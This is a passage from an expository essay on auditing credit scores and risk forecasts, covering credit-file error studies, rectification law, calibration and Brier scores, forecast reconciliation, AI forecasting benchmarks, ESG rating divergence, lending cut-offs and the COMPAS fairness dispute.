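According to SCHUFA's own figures, which Huertas reports, 83 percent of consumers stay in the same class under the new system, 9 percent move up and 8 percent move down, most commonly from "excellent" to "good". Because the switch alone can change a consumer's class, a reviewer has to calculate the scores before and after a correction under the same rule to see what the correction did.

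### How often credit files are wrong

The best-known measurement of errors in credit files comes from a December 2012 report to Congress by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. The study covered 1,001 consumers and 2,968 credit reports from the three large credit bureaus. An expert went through the reports with each participant, looking for mistakes that could affect a credit score. Participants then disputed these with the bureaus, and the researchers had the scores recalculated after any changes.

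Twenty-six percent of participants found at least one potentially important error in at least one of their reports. A bureau changed a report after the dispute for 21 percent of participants, and the score changed for 13 percent. About 5 percent moved into a better risk tier, where a lender might offer them a cheaper car loan. The FTC's figures can therefore be cited to say that a quarter of consumers have errors or that one in twenty do, depending on what counts as an error.

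The 21 percent is also only an approximate measure of false entries. US law requires bureaus to delete disputed information they cannot verify, so some deleted entries may have been true, but some rejected disputes may have been justified. In the FTC's 2015 follow-up of 121 participants whose disputes had not been fully resolved, 37 now accepted that the information was correct, while 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong.

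More recently, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, and the advocacy group WorkMoney asked volunteers to check their credit reports. In 2024 they reported that 44 percent had found at least one error and more than a quarter had found a serious one. The 44 percent is more comparable to the FTC's 26 percent than to its 21 percent, because it counts what people found and not what the bureaus changed. Even that comparison is loose, because people who suspect a problem are more likely to volunteer, and a misspelt name may count as an error without affecting the score. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't show that credit reports have become less accurate. A German auditor also can't use either figure to estimate how many of SCHUFA's files are wrong, since the entries, sources and rules for reporting debts differ.

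### Which errors the law corrects

Even a person who has found an error may not be able to force a correction. In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make their reports as accurate as possible. In *Sessa v. Trans Union* (2023), a federal appeals court rejected some courts' view that this requirement covered mistakes of fact but not disputes about what a contract meant. Trans Union had reported that Gia Sessa owed a large final payment on a leased car. She argued that her contract let her buy the car for that amount but did not require her to. The court held that the Act covers an error if it is "objectively and readily verifiable", even if someone has to read a contract to find it, and sent the case back to the lower court.

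In *Holden v. Holiday Inn Club Vacations* (2024), another appeals court applied the same test to a company that supplies information to a bureau. Two buyers had stopped paying for their timeshares and argued that their contracts had ended and they owed nothing more, but the company continued to report the debts. The court agreed that companies may have to investigate legal questions, but the buyers lost because it wasn't clear from the contracts whether they still owed the money.

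These courts separated easy questions from hard ones, not facts from value judgements. A court could decide whether the timeshare buyers owed the money, but the question was too difficult to expect the company to settle it when handling a dispute. An auditor should therefore not conclude that an entry was an opinion, or that it was true, because it fell outside the American test.

In the EU, Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. *Nowak* (2017) shows how this works for judgements. A trainee accountant in Ireland wanted to see his exam script, and the CJEU ruled that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. He could not use the right to correction to change wrong answers, because the script was supposed to record what he knew on the day. But the court said the data would be inaccurate if, for example, somebody had mixed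 up the scripts or a comment misrecorded what the examiner had thought. Correcting the comment would not change the examiner's opinion. In *YS* (2014), the court had already ruled that an applicant for a residence permit could not use data protection law to rewrite the authority's legal analysis.

*The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* (Häuselmann and Custers, European Journal of Law and Technology, 2024) concludes from European and national case law that people who want a correction must supply objectively verifiable evidence. This is easy for a date of birth, but predictions raise what the paper calls the *verifiability problem*. A person labelled a "high credit risk" can't show today that the label is wrong, because the future it describes has not happened, so the company can reject the request. When the paper was published, *Deldits*, a case about the recorded gender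 of a refugee in Hungary, was still pending before the CJEU. In March 2025 the court ruled that a state may ask for evidence that is reasonably needed to show an entry is inaccurate, but may not demand proof of surgery. The ruling helps people whose records are wrong, but people disputing a prediction still lack evidence about the future.

The problem is real, but narrower than Häuselmann and Custers suggest. A 14% chance of default is not inaccurate just because it is a probability, though they write that predictions are likely to be inaccurate for that reason. They also criticise an adviser to the CJEU for suggesting that people can correct the data behind a credit score but not the score itself. That limit would make little difference to the woman with the wrong address, because her score under the published points is 813 once SCHUFA corrects the date. It matters for people who accept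 their data and the calculation but still think the score is wrong for them. German courts that treat scores as value judgements also reject challenges from these people.

Häuselmann and Custers propose reversing the burden of proof. If a person contests an automated inference, the company would have to correct it as requested or stop using it, unless it can show that its own interests outweigh the person's. This would help people who can't see how a company reached its conclusion. But it would also let borrowers challenge accurate predictions, and the company would have to defend its interests even when the dispute is about accuracy. It would be better to require the company to produce the data, the calculation and evidence that the method predicts well.

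## Testing probabilities against outcomes

A correctly calculated score can still misstate the risk, and testing it takes many repayment records. Suppose a rival bureau had given TeamBank's applicant a 40% chance of default, compared with SCHUFA's 14%, and the bank had lent her the money. A default would have been about 2.9 times as likely under the rival's estimate (0.40 / 0.14), and repayment about 1.4 times as likely under SCHUFA's (0.86 / 0.60). Either outcome would have been only weak evidence for the estimate it favoured. A single case can refute a forecast only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

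### One person, several risks

It is also unclear what her true risk would be. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, discuss two interpretations of such a probability. In the first, 14% is the default rate among people with similar data. But if a lender records every online transaction, no two borrowers may be alike, so there is no group in which to count defaults. In the second, we imagine that nature assigns each person a probability and then draws the outcome. But nature might have assigned everyone either 0 or 1, and an observer who can't tell the two sorts of people apart would see the same repayment records as if everyone had a probability in between.

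Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviews studies that applied several valid models to the same patients. In the study he relies on most, Lemeshow and colleagues used two models to predict deaths among 11,320 intensive care patients. The models had similar accuracy, and their average predictions were one percentage point apart. Yet their predictions for individual patients differed by more than 20 points in 19.8% of cases, and by between 10 and 20 points in another 19.1%. One model used 12 risk factors and the other 13, but they shared only coma, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) and blood oxygen level.

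Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn pointed out in 1866 that every individual has countless attributes and so belongs to countless classes. The same patient may belong to a class with failing kidneys, of whom 40% die, and to a class under fifty, of whom 10% die.

Stern uses an example of six patients, three of whom will die, to show that equally accurate models can disagree about every patient. Each model puts three patients in a high-risk group, where two die, and three in a low-risk group, where one dies. Nine such groupings are possible, and no patient is in the same group in all nine. Stern concludes that such models sort a population by risk and do not measure a property of the patient. He would prefer doctors to speak of the risk of a heart attack "given the Framingham risk factors", a standard list for heart disease. Similarly, 14% was the woman's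 risk given SCHUFA's data and TeamBank's past borrowers.

### What many outcomes can refute

A score is *calibrated* if, for every risk v that it states, a share v of the people with that score go on to default:

P(default | stated risk = v) = v

Suppose a bureau gives 1,000 borrowers a 14% risk of default. If that is right and they default independently, the expected number of defaults is 140, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 11. The actual number will fall within 1.96 standard deviations of 140, or between roughly 118 and 162, about 95% of the time. If 190 borrowers default, the auditor has good grounds to reject the 14% figure. If 150 default, the result is consistent with 14%, but also with 15% or 16%. With only 100 borrowers, the range is roughly 7 to 21, so a true risk of 20% would often go unnoticed.

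Borrowers don't default independently in a recession or when a large local employer closes. The range is then wider than the formula gives, and 190 defaults may be the result of one bad year. An auditor should look at several years before concluding that the scorecard is wrong.

The total can also be right when the score is wrong for everyone. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 borrowers have recently moved and default at a rate of 24%, while the other 500 default at 4%. That makes 120 + 20 = 140 defaults, as predicted. An auditor who counted the two groups separately would find that 14% fits neither. *Multicalibration* is the stricter requirement that a score be calibrated within each of many such groups.

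### Why a calibrated score can be uninformative

A credit bureau could pass the basic calibration test by giving every borrower the average default rate as their score. If 14% of borrowers default and everyone's score is 14%, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but a bank can't use them to choose between applicants.

The *Brier score* can reveal this. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

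B = (1/n) × Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of people, fᵢ is the forecast for person i, and yᵢ is 1 if that person defaults and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. A default after a 14% forecast contributes (0.14 − 1)² = 0.7396, and a repayment contributes 0.14² = 0.0196. If 140 of 1,000 borrowers given this forecast default, the average is 0.1204.

Now suppose a second bureau gives the recent movers 24% and the others 4%. Both bureaus are calibrated, but the second has a Brier score of 0.1104. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a formula from Murphy (1973) that explains the difference:

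Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution

Uncertainty depends only on how common defaults are, and here it is 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.1204. The calibration error is zero for both bureaus. Resolution measures how far the default rates in a bureau's groups lie from the overall rate. It is zero for the bureau that treats everyone alike and 0.1² = 0.01 for the second bureau, whose groups each lie 10 percentage points from the overall rate.

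Forecasters can't improve their expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q = p. So if one model scores reliably better than another on the same cases, the worse model's forecasts can't be the true probabilities, though the better model's may not be either.

A score like this means little without a comparison. If only 1 borrower in 100 defaults, a forecast of 1% for everybody scores 0.0099, which looks far better than 0.1104 even though the forecast doesn't distinguish between borrowers. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares language models with a forecast based only on how often such events occur, using 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket.

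### What an auditor needs to see

Dwork and colleagues describe a medical board that audits a program for predicting whether patients will survive five years. The board receives patients' files with either their real outcomes or outcomes that a computer has drawn from the program's predictions. A patient with a 70% prediction, for instance, survives in 70% of such draws. The program is *outcome indistinguishable* if none of the board's tests can tell the two kinds of file apart by more than a small margin ε:

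|P(test says "real" on real files) − P(test says "real" on simulated files)| ≤ ε

One test might count deaths among smokers over seventy. The program fails if these deaths are much more common in the real files than in the simulated ones. If it passes them all, the board knows only that these particular tests did not show it to be wrong.

The tests can be stricter if the board sees more. With the least access, it sees only files and outcomes. With more, it might also see the prediction for each patient, query the program about patients outside the sample, or read the code. When the board sees the predictions, a program that passes its tests is roughly multicalibrated. When the board can query the program, it can check, for example, how the prediction would change if a patient were ten years older.

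Dwork and colleagues prove, under plausible assumptions, that a program may have to be far more complex to pass tests that can query it or inspect its code. They take this as scientific support for letting auditors query risk tools instead of giving them only a list of old predictions. SCHUFA's published points already allow such queries, but outsiders can't run even the weakest version of the test without repayment records.

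### Using a disagreement to improve a model

Stern's intensive care models disagreed about thousands of patients, and he saw no way to say which was right. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2023), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, argue that people who accept the same data can't keep up a disagreement on that scale, because the disagreement itself shows where to look for an error. Their algorithm, called Reconcile, has five steps:

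1. Choose how large a difference counts as a disagreement, say 5 percentage points, and what share of people may remain in dispute, say 5%.
2. Find everyone on whom models A and B disagree. Separate the people to whom A gives the higher risk from those to whom B does.
3. In each group, compare the average prediction of each model with the observed rate.
4. Find the worst error, which is the one with the largest squared gap multiplied by the group's share of the population. Shift that model's predictions for that group by the gap.
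5. Repeat until the models disagree on fewer than 5% of people.

Suppose the models agree on 8,000 of 10,000 borrowers. For the other 2,000, A predicts a 30% risk of default and B predicts 10%, so A's predictions imply 600 defaults and B's imply 200. In fact, 240 of them (12%) defaulted, so A's predictions were 18 points too high and B's were 2 points too low. The algorithm therefore lowers A's predictions for these borrowers to 12%, which improves A's Brier score across all borrowers by 0.2 × 0.18² = 0.00648. The models are now only 2 points apart, so the algorithm stops.

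It leaves B at 10%, although a true rate of 10% would usually produce about 174 to 226 defaults and B had 240. An auditor who cares about that 2-point difference has to test B separately.

Stern was right that valid models can disagree, as his six patients show, but Reconcile can use such disagreements to correct the models. Suppose model A's high-risk group contains the first and second of the three patients who die, plus one survivor, and model B's contains the first and third, plus a different survivor. A then rates two patients high-risk whom B rates low-risk, and one of these two dies. A predicted a 67% risk for them and B predicted 33%, but the observed rate is 50%. Both models are wrong by 17 points for these two patients, although both are perfectly calibrated overall. Six patients are too few to prove anything, but with a thousand patients in place of each, the algorithm would find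 the error and correct it.

The data must be new to both models, since a model may fit its own training data too well. Halving the share of people who may remain in dispute requires roughly eight times as many cases. For two models with Brier scores of 0.12 and the thresholds above, the algorithm is guaranteed to finish within 30,720 corrections, but in practice it seems much faster. Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tried it on five datasets, including one on German credit, and report that the models soon made almost identical predictions.

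Roth and colleagues insist that the result is agreement, not necessarily the truth. The weather records would look the same whether every day had a 50% chance of rain or God had fixed the rainy days at random before time began. Two forecasters who both said 50% every day would already agree, and only someone with better predictions could show them they were wrong.

They also discuss a man called Kasey, one of the 1% of people on whom two reconciled models still disagree. The algorithm gives no information about his true risk. But because there are few people like him, it is practical for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever prediction favours them. A lender could easily do the latter by using the lower of the two predicted risks.

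The correction applies only to people on whom A and B disagree, so A's owner has to keep running B to identify them. This is a drawback for credit scoring, because a bureau with a short public list of points would find it hard to explain a score corrected this way to consumers.

### Missing and altered outcomes

TeamBank refused the woman, so nobody knows whether she would have repaid. Machine learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

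Suppose a credit bureau gives each of 1,000 applicants a 14% risk of default, and 140 of them would default if they all got loans. The bank's staff also look at payslips and lend only to the 400 with the safest jobs, of whom 24 default. The bureau's estimate was right for the 1,000 applicants as a group, but it looks too high because the bank's records cover only the borrowers, who defaulted at a rate of 6%. The 600 refused applicants would have defaulted at a rate of 116 / 600, or about 19%.

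Reconcile can't fix this. Roth and colleagues assume that their sample represents the population, and note that if it doesn't, the models may still disagree about many people outside it. For example, two models could agree on everyone who got a loan but disagree widely on the people who were turned away.

A bank could lend to a random sample of applicants it would normally refuse. If it made 200 loans of 5,000 euros at a 14% risk, it should expect 28 defaults and could lose up to 140,000 euros on them, before counting interest and recovered debts. It would learn only that the default rate was probably between 9% and 19%. The bank could more cheaply check how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, but applicants who found another lender may be safer than those who found none.

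Decisions based on a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a hospital's model gives some patients a 30% chance of getting worse overnight. Nurses check on them every hour, and only 15% get worse. A calibration test would count this against the model, although its warning may have helped the patients. In lending, acting on a forecast can instead make it look more accurate, because charging risky borrowers more interest makes their instalments harder to pay. To judge such a forecast, an auditor has to know what care or interest rate it assumed and what the person received.

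Probabilities of rare events are hard to test even when the records are complete. If a very safe class of borrowers has a stated default rate of 1 in 1,000, and that rate is correct, there is a 37% chance of seeing no defaults in 1,000 loans. If the true rate is three times as high, the chance is still 5%, so 1,000 loans without a default barely rule out a risk three times the stated rate.

### Is there a way around waiting for outcomes?

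Wang (2026), an independent researcher, argues in the preprint *The Verification Tax* that a system's calibration cannot be judged from its answers alone, for example by asking it how sure it is or having another model grade it. If so, these methods cannot replace outcome data when outcomes are slow, missing or rare.

His proof compares two worlds, one where the system's confidence matches its accuracy and one where its confidence is off by a fixed amount. The system gives the same answers in both, because they don't depend on the outcomes. Anyone who sees only the answers must therefore make the same estimate of the calibration error in both worlds, and in at least one of them that estimate will be wrong by at least half that fixed amount.

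This reasoning is sound, but Wang gets the size of the error wrong. He lets the two worlds differ by up to 100 percentage points and adds the difference to a confidence that is already close to 100%, so the system would have to be right more than 100% of the time. A possible example is a system that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time in one world and never in the other. Any estimate made without outcomes will then be off by at least 45 points in one of the two worlds.

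It is also a worst-case result. An auditor who has seen how similar systems performed can usually dismiss the possibility that the system is never right. Wang acknowledges that the bound is for the worst case, but his abstract claims that evaluation without outcomes provides "exactly zero information", which doesn't follow.

He also applies the proof to language models that grade other models. The proof has less force there when the questions have known answers, because a grader may know the answer, such as the capital of Mongolia, and can use that knowledge in place of an outcome. The argument is much stronger for forecasts, such as who will default next year, because no grader knows the answers.

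Wang's experiments are weaker evidence than his proof. He tested whether a model's confidence was correlated with the size of its calibration error, and found no significant correlation in most cases (80% according to the abstract, 89% according to the results section). But one of the correlations he lists is −0.50 with a p-value of 0.67, which is what three data points would give, and a test that small would detect only extremely strong correlations.

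The preprint also sets a limit on what auditors can learn when they do have outcomes. With m checked cases and an error rate of ε, the uncertainty about the average calibration error is on the order of

(L × ε / m)^(1/3)

where L limits how quickly the calibration error can change as the stated confidence changes. For 1,000 borrowers whom a system expects to repay, 14% of whom default, and L = 1, this comes to about 5 percentage points. The range of 118 to 162 defaults was narrower, at about 2 points either way, because it tested a single stated risk. Here the auditor has to estimate the error at every level of risk from the same 1,000 people. Halving the uncertainty takes eight times as many cases.

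Wang's summary, "better models are harder to audit", holds only if the auditor wants more precision for better systems. By his formula, measuring the calibration error to within 5 percentage points takes about 800 cases if the system errs 10% of the time, and only 80 if it errs 1% of the time. Measuring it to within half the system's error rate takes 800 cases at 10% and 80,000 at 1%. Wanting more precision for better systems is sensible when the system screens for a rare cancer, but hardly for every credit score.

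The formula also assumes that the calibration error changes smoothly. A scorecard may violate this, for example if its risk estimates jump at the boundaries between classes.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

AI predictions are tested against outcomes most often in general forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test in which AI systems and people answer the same questions about future events. Its human standard is a group of *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. *Foresight Arena* (2026) lists Brier scores from 2024: 0.096 for superforecasters, 0.121 for the general public, and 0.122 to 0.136 for the best language models.

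The gap has since narrowed or closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its comparison with superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, which means that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction 41% of the time. This result is consistent with parity but doesn't prove it, because the test could miss a modest real difference.

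The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and has to extrapolate from those. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. In its reply, *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. The company sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a commercial interest in the result, but its objection is fair.

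It also examines whether the AI systems merely copy market prices, and cites an earlier finding that the forecasts of an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. A pseudonymous analyst, Dominus (2026), compared ForecastBench entrants with the market prices they received. By 11 August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters, and none had beaten the market price after he corrected for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the median superforecaster came closest. So the best AI may match the best people on these questions without either adding much to the information already in the market price.

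Tournaments with live human opponents avoid the problem of old forecasts. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AIs came second and fifth. But *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, August 2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had cautioned that such tournaments are more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head tests.

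Metaculus also runs a stricter comparison between its professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935), which is no real evidence of a difference. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20.03 points. Good Judgment's remark that the professionals win these contests "by a large margin" is therefore out of date. However, the result depends heavily on selecting the best bots, since a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points.

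These results concern specialised systems and questions whose answers are soon known, so they don't show that a bank's default model is accurate or that a chatbot's "probably" corresponds to any particular frequency. Advice also often depends on forecasts of what would happen under each option. The football player with the torn meniscus needs to know how her knee would fare with and without surgery.

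Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post based on conversations with the institute's researchers, says that AI systems did significantly worse on such "if" questions about a year earlier, and that the researchers believed they still trailed the best humans. Even a good answer may not isolate the effect of the choice. For example, people who have surgery may recover more slowly because their injuries were worse to begin with. To measure causal forecasts directly, the researchers are using the computer game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens, which is impossible with a real patient.

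Forecasts about the distant future are even harder to test. If a system predicts an event for 2050, an auditor in 2026 can check whether the prediction contradicts the system's other forecasts, but will have to wait 24 years for the outcome.

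## Choosing what to measure and where to set the cut-off

A forecast can be accurate and still predict the wrong thing. Before computing a rating, someone has to decide what it should predict, which criteria to use, how much weight to give each, and at what score the label or decision changes. Each of these choices rests partly on facts that a reviewer can check.

### What the score predicts

Many American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use software to help decide who gets one. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used commercial algorithm of this kind. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score.

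The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and its users treated this prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. But Black patients have less access to care, so health systems spend less on them than on equally ill White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They studied one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out, so the percentages may differ elsewhere.

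A calibration check would not have revealed the problem, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, the predictions of cost were equally good for both groups. Suppose two women have the same heart disease. One sees a specialist every month, and her care costs 12,000 dollars a year. The other lives far from a clinic, and her care costs 7,000. A perfect forecast of next year's costs will rank the first woman higher.

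The missing check is for *construct validity*, which is whether a measure captures what it is named for. A reviewer can check this by comparing the measure with other evidence about the same thing, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they compared a score for "need" with signs of illness. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional check of construct validity would have passed cost as a reliable measure of health care use. That is true if the construct is use. But the programmes used the score to identify need, and a reviewer who assessed it as a measure of need would have had good reason to fail it.

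Illness is one of several targets that could replace cost. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* says these programmes aim to find the patients who would benefit most from additional care. A very ill patient whose treatment is going well may benefit less from an extra nurse than a healthier one who keeps missing appointments. A hospital that mainly wants to prevent emergency admissions might prefer to predict avoidable costs. Medical records can show how much these targets differ, but the hospital has to decide which one the programme should serve.

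A credit score may be less reliable when people use it for something new. Suppose a landlord chooses tenants by a score that predicts whether people will repay loans. The score may be well calibrated for loans and still be a poor guide to rent, since many people pay their rent before anything else. The landlord would need to compare scores with records of rent payments to find out.

### Which criteria count, and how much

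Environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings grade companies on matters such as emissions, labour practices and how the board is run. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared the ratings that six agencies gave to 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas the correlation they calculated for credit ratings was 0.99. A company in the top tenth of one agency's ESG ratings could be below average in another's.

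Agencies can disagree because they cover different attributes (*scope*), use different indicators for the same attribute (*measurement*), or give the attributes different importance (*weight*). To find out how much each source contributes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or lobbying, and estimated how heavily each agency weighted each category. They then compared agencies in pairs, attributing differences from categories that only one agency covered to scope. For the shared categories, they recalculated both ratings with identical weights, so any remaining difference between those ratings came from measurement. They attributed the rest of the disagreement to weight.

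On average, measurement accounted for 56% of the divergence, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. When Berg and colleagues used a regression instead, scope mattered as much as measurement, and weight still mattered little.

Differences in scope and weight make up 44% of the disagreement between ratings, and these are disputes about the standard. Company records cannot settle whether lobbying belongs in an ESG rating. Berg and colleagues describe the remaining 56% as a fundamental disagreement about the underlying data, which is too strong. One agency may judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees. A company with low turnover and many lawsuits would get a good mark from the first and a bad mark from the second, even if both had their figures right. The agencies would disagree about construct validity, meaning which figure better measures labour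 practices. Purely factual disputes therefore make up at most 56% on the main method, and probably much less.

Some of it is factual. Whether the same person is chief executive and chair of the board is a matter of public record, yet two agencies' scores on this had a correlation of only 0.59. For membership of the UN Global Compact, a corporate responsibility initiative with a list of members, the correlation was 0.92. An auditor could check each mismatch to find out whether an entry was wrong, out of date or coded by a different rule.

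The agencies' overall opinions of a company also seem to affect its category scores. Berg and colleagues found that a company with a high score in one category tended to get high scores from the same agency in others. This *rater effect* explained about 15% of the variation in category scores. It may arise because analysts specialise in companies rather than topics, so their general impression of a company influences every score. S&P Global, a rating agency, suggested to the researchers that it may also arise because some agencies won't give a good score on any question a company leaves unanswered, whatever its performance. A reviewer who sees a low score for water should therefore ask whether the company wastes water or skipped the question.

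Differences in weights contributed little to the disagreement between ratings, even though some agencies had very different priorities. KLD and Moody's ESG, for example, shared none of their three most important categories. An auditor with limited time will learn more about ratings like these from checking the category scores than from arguing about the weights.

Berg (2025) expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, lack a single measurable outcome. Repayment records could show that a scorecard penalises a recent move too heavily, but there is no comparable record for checking how an ESG rating treats lobbying. A regulator could impose one set of criteria and weights, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose this because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. Berg favours standardising what companies disclose instead. This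 seems better, since it would help to settle the factual disputes and leave investors free to choose a rating that reflects their priorities.

### Deriving a cut-off

A lender who trusts the 14% risk of default still has to decide whether to lend. Let p be the probability of default, G the lender's gain from a repaid loan and L its loss from a default. The expected profit from the loan is

(1 − p) × G − p × L

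This is positive when G is greater than p × (G + L). The highest risk at which the lender can expect to break even is therefore

p* = G / (G + L)

Suppose a lender earns 300 euros on a repaid loan and loses 3,000 on a default. Its cut-off is 300 / 3,300, or about 9%. On an applicant with a 14% risk of default, it expects to lose 0.14 × 3,000 − 0.86 × 300 = 162 euros, so it refuses her. A second lender earns the same but holds the borrower's car as security and loses only 1,500 on a default. Its cut-off is 300 / 1,800, or about 17%. It expects to earn 48 euros on the same applicant, so it accepts her. The lenders agree about her risk, and neither has made a factual error.

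Rudner's argument that the evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be thus becomes a calculation, and a reviewer can check the numbers that go into it. If the first lender's books show that a default costs it 1,500 euros on average, its 9% cut-off is too low by its own reasoning. The reviewer can judge this one refusal without knowing the exact loss. With a gain of 300 euros and a risk of 14%, refusing is right only if a default costs the lender more than about 1,843 euros.

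The books can't settle whose gains and losses should count. The formula leaves out the applicant. Suppose a repaid loan would be worth 500 euros to her, and a default would cost her 1,000 in fees and later difficulties. If the first lender counted her interests equally with its own, its cut-off would be

(300 + 500) / (300 + 500 + 3,000 + 1,000) = 16.7%

and it would lend to her. A commercial bank may reply that it has to answer to its shareholders. A public bank whose founding law tells it to support people on low incomes would have a harder time defending the 9%.

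The formula also assumes that the lender has enough money for every loan worth making. A care programme with 200 places can't admit everyone who would benefit, so the number of places sets the cut-off. "High risk" then means only that a patient ranks among the top 200. A patient could lose that label next year without getting better, because other patients had become sicker.

### The dispute over COMPAS

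COMPAS is an American tool that rates from 1 to 10 how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of bias against black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of more than 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. COMPAS was about equally accurate for white defendants (59%) and black defendants (63%), but its errors differed. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely to have been rated low risk.

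The developer, Northpointe, analysed ProPublica's data and rejected the accusation in its *Response to ProPublica*. It pointed out that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups, since similar shares of black and white defendants with that rating reoffended. This property is called *predictive parity*.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both sides' figures could be right. Her formula links four quantities:

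FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the *base rate*, the share of a group who reoffend. PPV is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend. The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders who were rated high risk, and the false negative rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk. If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

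In the Broward data, the base rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. The table applies these rates to 1,000 people in each group, with an illustrative PPV of 60% and false negative rate of 40% for both.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 510 | 390 |
| Reoffend and had a high-risk rating | 306 | 234 |
| Do not reoffend | 490 | 610 |
| Do not reoffend but had a high-risk rating | 204 | 156 |
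| PPV | 306 / 510 = 60% | 234 / 390 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 204 / 490 = 42% | 156 / 610 = 26% |

To lower the false positive rate for black defendants to 26% without changing the PPV, the tool would have to miss about 63% of the black defendants who reoffend, instead of 40%. Better programming can't remove this conflict as long as the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes.

Evidence could settle the factual parts of the dispute. Northpointe complained that one of ProPublica's datasets contained overlapping time periods. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica admitted the error, which affected four of 10,985 defendants and did not change the result. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious error in how the two-year data had been constructed, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it also changes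 the PPV but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. Chouldechova used the same data, so her base rates are probably too high as well, but her proof only needs them to differ.

The real difference in offending between the two groups may not match the recorded one, because police records cover only people who were caught. If the police are quicker to arrest black offenders than white ones, policing accounts for part of the recorded gap, but we can't tell from the Broward figures how much.

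Even with complete records, the two sides would disagree about which equality matters. A judge has reason to want "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant, as predictive parity requires, while a defendant who will never reoffend has reason to care how likely people like him are to get the label anyway. Chouldechova calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and notes that much depends on what follows from a high score. People wrongly rated high risk may benefit if the score leads to drug treatment or help with housing, but they spend extra months in custody if it leads to a longer sentence. ProPublica's figures are therefore a much stronger objection to using COMPAS in sentencing than to using it to plan support.

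Critics also disagreed with ProPublica about the cut-off. ProPublica counted scores above 4 as high risk, and they thought 7 was a better threshold. Chouldechova found large differences in the error rates at both. She also cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as wrongly rating somebody high risk. By the lender's reasoning, a court that accepted a ratio of 2.6 should apply the label at any risk above 1 / (1 + 2.6), or about 28%. At a ratio of 15, the threshold would be about 6%. Both are below even the corrected reoffending rate of 36.2%, so a court that knew nothing about individual defendants would have to rate all of them high risk. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to reject the cost ratios, perhaps because they give too little weight to an innocent person's freedom, but reoffending statistics can't show how much weight it should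 have.

### What Loomis could check

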